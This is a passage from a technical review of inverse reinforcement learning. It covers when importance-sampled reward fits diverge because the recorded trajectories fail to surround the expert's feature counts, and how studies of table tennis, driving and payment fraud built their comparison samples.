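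Leaving out the ratio helps for choices that have nothing to do with the reward. Suppose the agent also switches a light on or off at each step, and the light affects neither the features nor what happens later. If the sampling policy has the light on 80% of the time and the baseline 50%, the ratios for the light alone multiply the mean squared weight by 1.56 per step, or about $5\times10^9$ over 50 steps. Leaving out these ratios removes this part of the variance and keeps the same target for the fitted $\theta$.

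## Since 2016: when the samples miss what the expert does

Weights are uneven, and the estimate noisy, when only a few of the recorded trajectories resemble what the fitted model does. In the worst case, none do. Finn and colleagues, in their second 2016 paper, treat this as a cause of very high variance. The variance appears across repeated samples, because a sample that happens to include the missing kind of trajectory gives it an enormous weight. But an analyst usually has only one sample, and if it lacks the trajectories that matter, its weights can be nearly equal and its estimate stable but badly wrong.

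### When the reward weights have no finite solution

Write $r_n=U(\tau_n)/\pi(\tau_n)$ for the ratio of each recorded trajectory and $\bar r$ for the average ratio. The dual estimated from $N$ recordings is

$$\hat g(\theta)=\sum_i\theta_i\hat f_i-\sum_i\epsilon_i|\theta_i|-\ln\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N r_n\exp\Big(\sum_i\theta_i f_i^{\tau_n}\Big)$$

Whether the importance-weighted objective has a maximum depends on the convex hull of the recorded feature counts, which is the set of all their weighted averages. With one feature, the hull is the interval from the lowest recorded count to the highest.

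Suppose no point of the hull lies within the margins $\epsilon_i$ of the expert's counts. The hull and the set of permitted counts are then closed, bounded, convex and disjoint, so some direction $z$ separates them. Every permitted count lies further along $z$ than every recorded count, by at least

$$\Delta=\sum_i z_i\hat f_i-\sum_i\epsilon_i|z_i|-\max_n\sum_i z_i f_i^{\tau_n}>0$$

Now set $\theta=\alpha z$ and let $\alpha$ grow. No exponential in the dual exceeds the one for the recording furthest along $z$, so

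$$\hat g(\alpha z)\ \ge\ \alpha\Delta-\ln\bar r$$

The right-hand side has no upper limit, so the dual has no maximum and gradient ascent makes the reward weights larger forever.

If some weighted average of the recordings does fall within the margins, with weights $p_n$, then Jensen's inequality gives $\hat g(\theta)\le\sum_n p_n\ln(Np_n/r_n)$ for every $\theta$, so the dual is bounded above. If all the $p_n$ can be positive, a finite $\theta$ reaches the maximum. If the permitted counts only touch the edge of the hull, some $p_n$ must be zero. Exponential weights are never zero, so $\theta$ still grows without limit, but more and more slowly.

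Statisticians know this result from exponential families, the class that includes this model. *Existence of maximum likelihood estimates in exponential random graph models* (Bayly, Khanna and Lindsey, 2022) proves it for models of networks, where the statistics might be the numbers of links and triangles. A maximum-likelihood estimate exists exactly when the target statistics lie in the interior of the hull of the achievable ones. If the target is outside the hull, the likelihood has no upper bound, and the model's probability concentrates on the most extreme networks. *Likelihood-based Inference for Exponential-Family Random Graph Models via Linear Programming* (Krivitsky, Kuvelkar and Hunter, 2022) gives the version for a likelihood estimated from sampled networks, which corresponds to the fit here without margins.

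In the two-action example with $H=50$, the highest count among 1,000 random runs is about 36 and the expert's count is 45, so the gradient never falls below 9. With a step size of 0.1, $\theta$ passes 90 after 100 steps and 900 after 1,000, so the reported value of $\theta$ depends on when the optimiser stopped.

With several features, $\theta$ still settles on a stable direction when the fit diverges. If the steps are small and there are no margins, $\theta$ points from the nearest point of the hull towards the expert's counts. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm would give the same direction if the recorded trajectories were the policies it had found so far, since it maximises the margin between them and the expert. This direction can be useful, but the length of $\theta$ is not meaningful.

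More features make the condition harder to meet. Ball-in-a-cup had 290, and the hull of 290 or fewer recordings has no volume in a 290-dimensional space, so without margins almost any expert average lies outside it. Even if the expert's average were at the exact centre of a symmetric sampling distribution, 580 recordings would have only an even chance of enclosing it. Bayly and colleagues also warn about "skinny" hulls, which arise when some statistics constrain others. With a hull like that, a small error is enough to push the target outside.

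An analyst can test the condition before fitting anything. Krivitsky and colleagues use a linear program that searches for a separating plane, and adding $\sum_i\epsilon_i|z_i|$ to its objective allows for margins. They also describe how a widely used network package responds when the test fails. The package moves the target towards the centre of the sampled points until it is inside the hull, fits the model, draws new samples from that model, and repeats until the original target is inside. With a fixed set of recordings, only the first round is possible, so the model is fitted to the moved target instead of the real expert's.

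### Healthy diagnostics on a sample with a hole

At $H=2$, suppose the three recorded runs are $ab$, $ba$ and $bb$. At $\theta=\ln 9$ their importance weights are 9, 9 and 1. The effective sample size looks healthy at 2.2 out of 3, even though the missing run $aa$ has 81% of the true probability. The estimated count of $a$ is 0.95 instead of 1.8. As $\theta$ grows without limit, the effective sample size falls only to 2.

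More recordings may not help. For example, a controller that never picks $a$ twice in a row might produce $ab$, $ba$ and $bb$ a third of the time each. Three thousand of its runs would never include $aa$, yet their effective sample size is about 2,200. No run has more than 0.05% of the total weight, so the sample also passes Chatterjee and Diaconis's check on the largest weight.

If the sampling policy is known, the ratios $U/\pi$ give another check. Their average should be 1 when the sampler can produce everything the baseline can. For this controller it is 0.75, which shows that a quarter of the baseline's probability is missing, but not that this quarter holds most of the expert's behaviour. Over a long horizon, the average can be so close to 1 that the check is useless. If a controller flips a coin at each of 50 steps but never picks $a$ more than 36 times, the average ratio is 0.9995,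 although the expert picks $a$ more than 36 times in 99.97% of runs.

All these diagnostics use only the recorded trajectories, so they cannot measure how much the fitted reward would favour a trajectory missing from the record. The hull test does better because it also uses the demonstrations, and it rejects the samples in both examples. But passing it is only weak evidence that the samples are adequate. The log of agents who always pick $a$ or always pick $b$ passes, since its counts of 0 and 2 enclose 1.8, but it gives only half the correct $\theta$.

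### Wider margins and penalties

A margin wide enough to reach the hull always restores a finite answer. The table shows what happens at $H=50$ with 1,000 random runs and the Hoeffding margins of Boularias and colleagues, taking $\delta=0.95$, no discounting and a demonstrated average of 45:

| Demonstrations | Margin | Count the model must reach | Learned $\theta$, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
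| 10 | 19.7 | 25.3 | 0.02 |
| 25 | 12.5 | 32.5 | 0.7 |
| 40 | 9.9 | 35.1 | 1.45 |
| 50 | 8.8 | 36.2 | grows without limit |

With ten demonstrations, the fit exists because the margin allows almost purely random behaviour. More demonstrations narrow the margin, and at about 50 the fit fails. The value of 1.45 is also too high, because an exact sum over all trajectories would give about 0.86 for the same target. The sample contains too few runs near its upper edge, so the fit needs a larger $\theta$ to reach the target.

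An L1 penalty acts as a margin, so it can fail in the same way. An L2 penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\theta^2$ eventually outgrows the linear rise of the dual, so $\theta$ is finite for any sample. But $\theta$ settles where the remaining gap of about 9 equals $\lambda\theta$, so it depends on $\lambda$ and is 9 for $\lambda=1$ and about 1.1 for $\lambda=10$. A $\lambda$ of about 4.2 gives the correct 2.2, but that value can't be determined from the recordings.

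Neural-network costs have no fixed feature counts, so the hull condition applies to every cost the network can represent. If any of these gives the demonstrations a lower average cost than every sample, scaling it up lowers the loss without limit, and a flexible network can nearly always find one. Finn and colleagues note that L1 and L2 penalties on the parameters are often insufficient for such networks, because different parameters can have very different effects on the cost.

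### Adding the demonstrations

Guided cost learning avoided unbounded objectives by adding the demonstrations in each batch to the samples. This satisfies the hull condition because the expert's average is an average of the demonstrations, so it always lies in a hull that contains them.

But the result depends on the estimated density of the demonstrations. Suppose an analyst adds ten demonstrations to the 1,000 random runs at $H=50$ and gives them the same ratio as the others, as if the random agent had produced them. The fit then returns a $\theta$ of about 0.4, compared with 2.2 under the correct density. If the analyst wrongly estimates that the expert picks $a$ 85% of the time, the fit returns about 1.7, the log-odds of 85%. The demonstrations hold nearly all the weight, so the method only converts the analyst's density estimate into a reward.

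If the sample set consists only of demonstrations with equal ratios, the estimated count equals the expert's at $\theta=0$, so the gradient is zero from the start and the method learns nothing.

Using the current model as the density estimate, as Finn and colleagues suggest, does not help when no sample resembles the demonstrations. Here the lowest count among ten demonstrations is typically about 41, and the highest among the random runs is 36. So $\theta$ still grows without limit, but the gradient now shrinks towards zero, so the fit can look converged.

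### A broader sampler

Choosing each action by coin flip misses the expert's behavior, because almost all 50-step trajectories contain about 25 choices of $a$. This happens even though the coin flip gives every trajectory the same probability, which in one sense makes it as broad as any sampler. Variety in the feature counts matters more than variety in the action sequences.

Suppose each run draws its own rate of picking $a$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and keeps it throughout. Every count from 0 to 50 is then equally likely, so 1,000 runs contain about 20 of each. Building this sampler doesn't require knowing the expert's rate. The importance weights use the density of the whole mixture, which is $1/\big(51\binom{50}{k}\big)$ for a trajectory with $k$ choices of $a$. At $\theta=\ln 9$ the effective sample size is about 150, compared with 48 for a sampler fixed at 80% and less than 1 for the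 coin flip.

This is the most convincing of the repairs because it supplies the missing trajectories. However, the effective sample size falls as more things can vary, and with three independent choices at every step, each with its own rate, it drops to about 3. The method also needs new runs, or a log that happens to contain agents with very different habits.

### Pessimism about unseen actions

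Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from recordings alone, usually with a known reward. It also has a coverage problem, since the data can't correct an overestimated value for an action that nobody tried. The common remedy is to subtract from each value estimate a penalty that grows with the estimate's uncertainty. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the policy then avoids thinly covered regions even if their true value is high.

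Pessimism can work well for learning a policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that a pessimistic learner can still do well when the data cover the best option poorly, as long as they cover another good option well. Pessimism is more questionable for learning a reward. According to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), the classic model-free form of pessimism is equivalent to assigning the lowest possible reward to every state-action pair outside the dataset. The reward is the result of inverse reinforcement learning, so an assumption about unseen actions would look like a finding about the expert.

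Park (2025), in *BiCQL-ML*, brings pessimism into reward learning. The method learns a reward $r$ and a function $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward expected after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and it alternates between them:

1. Fit $Q$ to the current reward on the recorded transitions, while adding the penalty $\alpha\big(\ln\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}-Q(s,a)\big)$ for each recorded action $a$. This lowers $Q$ for actions that the data lack and raises it for those they contain.
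2. Move the reward towards $Q(s,a)-\gamma\ln\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s',a')}$, where $s'$ is the recorded next state.

Park explains that directly raising the likelihood of the expert's actions would not work in step 2, because that likelihood does not depend on the reward while $Q$ is fixed.

The role of the penalty is clearest if $Q$ and $r$ are tables with one entry per state and action. Solving step 1 and substituting the result into step 2 shows that each round changes the reward by

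$$\alpha\Big(1-\frac{\pi_Q(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}\Big)$$

where $\pi_Q$ is the policy proportional to $e^{Q}$ and $\beta$ is how often the dataset picks $a$ in $s$. Without the penalty ($\alpha=0$) the reward would never move. With it, the reward stops changing when $\pi_Q$ imitates the dataset.

In the two-action example, expert-only data give a reward gap of $\ln 9\approx2.20$ between $a$ and $b$. If half of the data come from a random agent, $a$ makes up 70% of the choices in the dataset and the gap falls to 0.85. Non-expert recordings therefore dilute the expert's behaviour, whereas the 2011 method uses them as a contrast to it.

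If the data never contain $b$, the penalty in the table version keeps lowering $Q$ for $b$ forever. The penalty affects the reward only indirectly. Step 2 trains the reward only on recorded pairs, so the reward of $b$ is whatever the neural network extrapolates.

Park tested BiCQL-ML on four simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant) with one or ten expert trajectories and 42 random seeds. He compared it with behavioural cloning, which copies actions directly, and two other imitation methods, DAC and ValueDICE. With one trajectory, BiCQL-ML did best on every robot except HalfCheetah, where ValueDICE was slightly better. With ten, ValueDICE came close to BiCQL-ML on HalfCheetah and Hopper. Park reports the returns as learning curves, without a table of final scores.

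These results give little evidence about coverage. Park evaluated the learned reward by training a policy on it by trial and error in the simulator, so the last stage was not offline, whereas behavioural cloning never needs the simulator. The comparison also left out Offline ML-IRL, a much more closely related 2023 method that penalises state-action pairs where its learned dynamics model is uncertain. Park's proof that the expert is optimal under the learned reward assumes that the demonstrations are informative enough to determine that reward, which is in doubt when data are missing.

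In *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) create the missing actions instead. They train a diffusion policy, a model that turns random noise into expert-like actions step by step. The policy gives the direction in which a small change would make an action more typical of the expert. If the expert follows the maximum-entropy model, this direction gives the slope of $Q$, after a correction for the reference policy. An extra term keeps $Q$ for each expert action above that of slightly perturbed copies by a set margin. The term compares only nearby actions because several different actions may be equally good in one state.

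The slope leaves an unknown constant in each state, which a second stage estimates before a third computes the reward. Chen and colleagues report training two to three times faster than the fastest competing method, with equal or better reward recovery, on maze, kitchen, robot-hand and block-pushing tasks. The perturbed copies apply the idea of sampling near a demonstration to single actions. They supply unrecorded actions, but not the states those actions would lead to.

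*Reward Compatibility* (2025) shows that when recordings come only from a deterministic expert, a reward is certain to explain the expert regardless of the unseen transitions only if it makes the expert's action the best immediate choice in every visited state. Suppose an expert always takes the left of two doors because a reward lies behind it. Without a recording of the right door, nobody can rule out that it leads to the same reward, so the true explanation fails the test, while a reward for opening the left door passes.

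### Coverage for the reward and coverage for the policy

The hull condition concerns only feature counts, so the recordings need not visit the expert's states. In the 2011 gridworld, the method learned a good reward from ten random runs that left at least nine tenths of the state-action pairs untried. Recordings can also cover every state and action and still fail the condition. In the two-action task, which has only one state, a thousand random runs contain about 25,000 examples of each action, but no run has a feature count near the expert's. Weighting single steps instead of whole runs would fix this, because the expert's average of 0.9 per step lies between the recorded values of 0 and 1.

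Fitting a reward therefore requires recordings that vary in every feature that matters and whose feature counts surround the expert's. Otherwise, as with driving off the road, the reward can be misleading where the expert never goes. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) allows for this limit by defining a valid reward as one under which the expert's policy earns the most overall, even if that policy is not optimal in states the expert never reaches.

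To train a policy on the finished reward without a simulator or a known model, the recordings must show what actions lead to. With either one, the learner can generate whatever states it needs, and the main risk is that it reaches states where the reward is an extrapolation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a guarantee for pessimistic learners that depends on how well the data cover the states and actions the optimal policy visits, not the whole space. Here the optimal policy is the one for the learned reward, so an error in the reward can also lead the learner to states the recordings don't cover.

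Recordings of varied, mostly poor behaviour can also help with this second requirement. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) studies offline learning for job scheduling with a known reward. It argues that a conservative learner trained on narrow datasets cannot tell bad actions from untried ones, and that random schedules supply many of the missing alternatives. The advantage of random data shrank or reversed when the trajectories were incomplete or the reward did not track the final objective. A learned reward can easily have the second problem, since it may fit the expert's counts without measuring progress towards the expert's goal.

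## 2014 to 2026: recorded human play and driving as the sample set

An analyst who cannot collect new runs can still get varied samples. Table tennis researchers recorded players of very different ability, and driving researchers used a planner to list what a driver might have done.

### Losing players as the non-expert samples

Muelling, Boularias and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Strategies in Table Tennis using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied what a good player aims for when choosing where to return the ball. Nobody has a model of how a human opponent responds to a shot, so they used methods that need only recordings. Motion-capture cameras tracked the ball and the players' upper bodies. Each trajectory was a rally, and each step was one stroke. The action was where the ball bounced on the opponent's side of the table, with its speed and direction.

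Eight people took part. Five rarely played, and three had trained in a club for at least eight years. One of the club players was the opponent for the other seven, who each played him three times: ten minutes of cooperative play aimed at long rallies, a competitive game in which he returned the ball "nicely", and a game in which both tried to win.

Only one of the seven beat him, taking 41 of 75 points in the last game, which supplied the expert demonstrations. The non-expert trajectories came from all the games of the six players who lost, plus the winner's cooperative game. The scores of the losers' competitive games add up to 526 rallies, which is plenty for 20 reward features. Even the weakest player won a few points, so the sample contained both won and lost rallies, and the expert's average result lay between a win and a loss.

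Muelling and colleagues describe their relative entropy gradient as importance sampling, but their weights contain only the exponentiated reward and a reference distribution, which they set to uniform. They do not divide by the probability that the recorded players would produce each rally, so the recorded games act as the baseline. That baseline suits a study of what makes the winner better than the losers, but it is less suitable for training a table tennis robot, which they suggest as a later use.

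Using the same opponent throughout helps the unknown dynamics cancel, since his responses are part of the environment. But in two of the three games he followed instructions to play differently, which made the environment easier than in the expert's demonstrations, and no importance weight corrects for this.

### How the three methods compared

The other two methods adapt Abbeel and Ng's maximum-margin algorithm. The first replaces the planning step with a search for the recorded game with the highest reward under the current weights. The second compares the expert's next few strokes from each state with what the non-experts did from similar states.

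Muelling and colleagues fitted each method seven times, each time leaving out one loser or the expert's cooperative game. They also held back 20 of the expert's rallies. They then measured how much less reward per stroke the left-out games earned than the expert's, ignoring the feature for winning or losing the rally:

| Left-out games | Points won in the competitive game | Maximum margin, whole games | Maximum margin, similar states | Relative entropy |
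|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive 1 | 13 of 46 | 1.01 | 1.16 | 0.70 |
| Naive 2 | 17 of 50 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Naive 3 | 10 of 43 | 0.90 | 1.24 | 0.60 |
| Naive 4 | 5 of 38 | 1.16 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Naive 5 | 17 of 50 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Skilled 1 | 20 of 53 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Expert, playing cooperatively | n/a | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Each method sets its own scale for the weights, so only the order within a column is meaningful. Relative entropy and the whole-game method ranked the six losers identically, with Naive 4 furthest from the expert, which matches the scores. The similar-states method ranked Naive 3 last, which matches the opponent's opinion of who played worst. Six players are too few to show that one method is better.

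All three methods ranked Naive 2 closest to the expert, ahead of Skilled 1, who won more points. Muelling and colleagues suggest that Naive 2 chose shots much as the expert did but executed them badly, or that the features omit something that distinguishes the two players. Relative entropy also placed the expert's cooperative game further from his competitive play than the games of Naive 5 or Skilled 1. This suggests that the reward reflects a player's goals more than their skill.

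Winning the rally had the largest weight under every method. Among the other features, the expert stood out for playing diagonally to the opponent's backhand and for placing the ball far to the side of the opponent's racket. Under relative entropy, the expert's advantage on this sideways distance was about 0.40 larger just before the end of a rally than on average. His advantage on the diagonal angle peaked one stroke earlier. Muelling and colleagues infer that his tactic was to drive the opponent into the backhand corner and then play to the open side.

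The two methods whose weights Muelling and colleagues analysed in detail agreed on the main features and disagreed on minor ones. For example, the methods gave opposite signs to the distance from the opponent along the length of the table. Significance tests supported the main features at the 5% level, but Muelling and colleagues tested ten features and mention no correction for the number of tests, and most of the significant p-values were between 0.01 and 0.05. The study also had only one expert and one opponent, so the preference for the backhand may reflect that opponent's weakness. They did not train an agent on the reward, so the study shows that the reward can tell players apart, but not whether maximising it would produce good play.

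### A planner's list in place of the sum

A recording of traffic contains no bad drivers to order. It does contain the position and speed of every car, and engineers have good models of how a car moves. Several groups therefore generate the alternatives themselves:

1. Take one moment from the recording, with the positions and speeds of the car and the vehicles around it.
2. Have a planner list $M$ trajectories of a few seconds that start from that moment, such as staying in the lane at various speeds or changing lanes.
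3. Predict what the other vehicles would do in each case and compute the feature counts.
4. Exponentiate each trajectory's reward and divide by the sum over the list, $Z_i(\theta)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\exp(\theta\cdot f^{\tau_m})$, which is the partition function for moment $i$.
5. Move the reward weights by the human's feature counts minus the list's weighted average, and repeat over all recorded moments.

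Suppose a driver comes up behind a slow car, and the list has three entries. Staying behind loses 5 units of speed and causes no discomfort. A gentle lane change loses 1 unit of speed and causes 1 of discomfort. A sharp lane change loses no speed and causes 3 of discomfort. If both features have a weight of −1, the rewards are −5, −2 and −3, and the probabilities are 4%, 71% and 26%. The driver chose the gentle change. The model's average discomfort is 1.48, compared with the driver's 1, so the next step increases the penalty on discomfort.

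The result depends on which trajectories the planner lists. If it lists ten slightly different sharp lane changes instead of one, the probability of the gentle change falls from 71% to 21% under the same weights. The fit must then penalise discomfort more heavily to explain the same driver.

The dynamics do not cancel here as they did in the 2011 method, because nobody drove the planner's alternative trajectories. Their outcomes come from a vehicle model and a forecast of the surrounding traffic.

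### Recorded drivers at roundabouts and on the highway

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, learned linear rewards from recorded traffic at two roundabouts in the INTERACTION dataset. They used 113 trajectories of cars driving freely (80 for training) and 233 pairs in which one car merged in front of or behind another (150 for training).

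The planner finds collision-free paths, smooths them so that a car could follow them, and then adds speed profiles. It starts from the fastest speed profile the car can manage, since drivers tend to want to save time, and varies it. For a merge, it does this separately for yielding and for going first, so that the samples include both decisions. The planner runs once, before training, and takes about a minute for the whole training set.

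They compared the method with guided cost learning and two others. One approximates the reward near each demonstration, as Levine and Koltun did in 2012, and the other replaces the whole sum with the single best trajectory under the current weights.

| Method | Error, free driving | Error, merging | Error, free driving at a new site | Training time, free driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list (Wu and colleagues) | 0.21 m | 0.066 m | 0.74 m | 6 min |
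| Approximation near the demonstration | 0.23 m | 0.14 m | 0.90 m | 60 min |
| Single best trajectory | 0.29 m | 0.14 m | 0.89 m | 1,800 min |
| Guided cost learning | 3.73 m | 1.53 m | 46.70 m | 40 min |

The error is the average distance between the predicted and real trajectories. Wu and colleagues' method also gave the real trajectories the highest likelihood, but that measure favours it because they computed the likelihood over lists from their own planner, and the other methods did not train on those lists.

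The table does not show that fixed samples beat adaptive ones, because guided cost learning had to learn its own features with neural networks from 80 trajectories, while the other three methods received four hand-chosen features. The 2016 robot experiments had the opposite flaw, because the fixed-sample method had to learn a neural-network cost.

Among the methods that use a fixed list of trajectories, only Wu and colleagues' tries to correct for how the planner fills the list. It divides the feature space into bins and resamples until each bin holds about the same number of trajectories. Without this step, the average error in free driving rose from 0.21 m to 0.26 m, and all 33 test trajectories became less likely. In merging, the likelihood also fell, but the average error improved slightly, from 0.072 m to 0.067 m.

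Evening out the features makes the baseline uniform over feature counts, whereas dividing by the sampling probability makes it uniform over trajectories. In the two-action example with 50 steps, a list with equal numbers of runs at every count from 0 to 50 gives $\theta\approx0.18$, while a uniform baseline over trajectories gives 2.20, although the fitted model has an average count of 45 in both cases. For driving, the uniform baseline over features is arguably better, since a driver deciding whether to yield doesn't care how many similar paths a planner can draw for each choice. But the weights then depend on the bins, and Wu and colleagues say the distance measure they used to build them is not necessarily the best.

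In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Wu and Lv (2020) assume that a driver imagines several possible trajectories, anticipates how each would turn out, and picks one with a probability that grows exponentially with its reward. Under this assumption, the sum over the planner's list of trajectories is exact and needs no correction if drivers imagine the same options in the same proportions. Recorded traffic can't confirm that they do.

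One study fitted a separate reward for each driver in NGSIM, recordings of US highway traffic, and compared these with a single reward for all drivers. The personal rewards reproduced the drivers' trajectories more accurately, and both did better than the baselines. Accuracy also depended on predicting how other cars would react, including whether they would brake for the driver's manoeuvre. An error in that prediction changes the features of the alternative trajectories, and the error then ends up in the fitted reward as if it were the driver's preference.

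### Large lists and a changing reward

*Planning on the fast lane* (Rosbach, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses a planner that produces about 2,500 trajectories each time it replans. The demonstrations came from a simulator, where a version of the same planner with a hand-tuned reward drove around an oval track among up to 15 slower cars. In one hour of driving, it replanned about 17,000 times and produced more than 40 million candidate trajectories.

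They trained a neural network to predict 15 new reward weights at every replanning step from the features of the candidate trajectories, rather than learning one fixed set. For training, the planner generated the candidates in advance under random reward weights. The partition function is a plain sum over these candidates, with no correction for how they were sampled. An attention mechanism lets the network concentrate on human-like trajectories when it predicts the weights, but the sum still includes every candidate.

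With a single fixed set of weights, the planner's best trajectory was on average 0.116 from the demonstration. The best network reduced this to 0.081, while an earlier network with five times as many parameters reached 0.088. Most of the gain therefore came from letting the reward change with the situation. But a network that takes the list as input can adapt its weights to the way the planner fills it, so the rewards may not suit a different planner. Rosbach and colleagues show the system driving by itself in a video but report no figures for that driving, such as collision rates.

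*Learning Reward Models for Cooperative Trajectory Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kurzer, Bitzer and Zöllner, 2022) corrects for the sampling but does not use a fixed list of trajectories. It adapts guided cost learning to a planner that explores possible actions with a search tree. After each change to the reward, the planner draws new trajectories, choosing each action with a probability that grows with its estimated value. The method then divides each trajectory's exponentiated reward by the product of these probabilities. The correction is incomplete because the probabilities cover only the choice among explored actions, not the chance that the search explored them.

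The demonstrations again came from the planner, with 50 trajectories of 10.4 seconds in each of six traffic scenarios. Kurzer and colleagues compared the learned rewards with one that they had tuned by hand over many days:

| Change from the hand-tuned reward, averaged over scenarios | Linear reward | Neural-network reward |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs with a collision | +1 point | 0 |
| Share reaching the desired speed | +47 points | +45 points |
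| Share reaching the desired lane | −6 points | −4 points |
| Distance from the expert trajectories | −0.39 m | −1.06 m |

The averages do not show one poor result, in a scenario where the car must change lanes to let another merge. With the linear reward, the car collided in 5 percentage points more runs and ended up 1.54 m further from the expert. Training also stopped improving at a distance of 1.98 m with the linear reward and 1.30 m with the neural network. This suggests that a linear reward on these features could not express the planner's behaviour, since the sampler could produce anything the expert could.

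### Why short lists of manoeuvres work

A five-second drive at ten steps a second has 100 steering and acceleration values, too many for importance weights to be useful under random sampling. A planner avoids this problem because it doesn't choose the values independently. If it describes each manoeuvre by the car's final speed and position across the road, it can list all 2,500 combinations of 50 speeds and 50 positions.

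Each recorded moment has its own partition function, so the model can't attribute a lucky starting position to the driver's choice. Each candidate has a single predicted outcome, so there are no lucky outcomes to favour. Uncertainty about other drivers remains, but it is now part of the forecast.

The list can also be built around the human's choice. Rosbach and colleagues replace each demonstration with the closest trajectory the planner can produce, so the replacement is always in the list. This introduces a small error, so in their tests even perfect imitation would not have reached a distance of zero. Wu and colleagues sum only over generated trajectories during training, so the human's feature counts can lie outside the range of the list. In that case, only the L1 penalty keeps the weights finite, if it is large enough.

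A short window can leave out the reason for a manoeuvre. A driver who moves to the right lane for an exit two kilometres ahead gets no benefit from it within five seconds. Unless a feature marks the route, the fit can explain the move only as a preference for the right lane. Rosbach and colleagues included progress towards the destination in their network's inputs, and used a second network to combine the weights from the last ten planning steps, to keep the car from switching plans during a manoeuvre.

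### Payments and other logged records

Most organisations that keep logs have only records of the people they want to understand, with no planner and no recordings from deliberately varied players. Oh and Iyengar (2019), in *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn a reward from one person's or vehicle's past movements and flag new movements that score low under it. They describe their method as closely related to the relative entropy method, but they generate the comparison trajectories from a policy they keep improving, as guided cost learning does. They also learn a distribution over rewards instead of a single one, so that the system can pass uncertain cases to a person. More recent methods that keep the log fixed, such as Park's BiCQL-ML (2025), no longer estimate a sum over trajectories.

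*Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to payment fraud at Ant International. The demonstrations are sequences of payments by known fraudsters. Each action sets the card, device, amount and waiting time of the next payment, and a fixed model adapted from the company's risk-control system predicts whether the payment succeeds. The learned policy generates artificial fraud to train detectors. The reward is linear, so analysts can see which behaviours it favours, such as switching cards on the same device after a rejection. He and colleagues report that the generated sequences improved fraud detection more than sequences from competing generators, and that tests in the live system confirmed the benefit.

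This method also samples adaptively. After each reward update, the policy trains on the new reward and generates new sequences, each starting from the opening payments of a real one. The update compares plain averages of the features, without the importance weights that guided cost learning uses to correct for a policy that has not fully adapted to the current reward.

The fraud records still affect the reward through the list of possible next payments. Some entries copy changes between consecutive payments in the records, and others combine cards, devices and amounts at random. The policy can only choose from this list, so the mix of entries acts as its baseline. Suppose fraudsters switch cards after a rejection nine times in ten, random entries switch half the time, and the policy's entropy term has a strength of 1. With long lists, the reward for switching would be about 2.20 if all the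 entries were random, about 1.35 if half were copied from the records, and zero if all were copied, because choosing at random from the list would then already reproduce the habit. An analyst who reads the weights as a ranking of fraud tactics could therefore overlook the most common ones.
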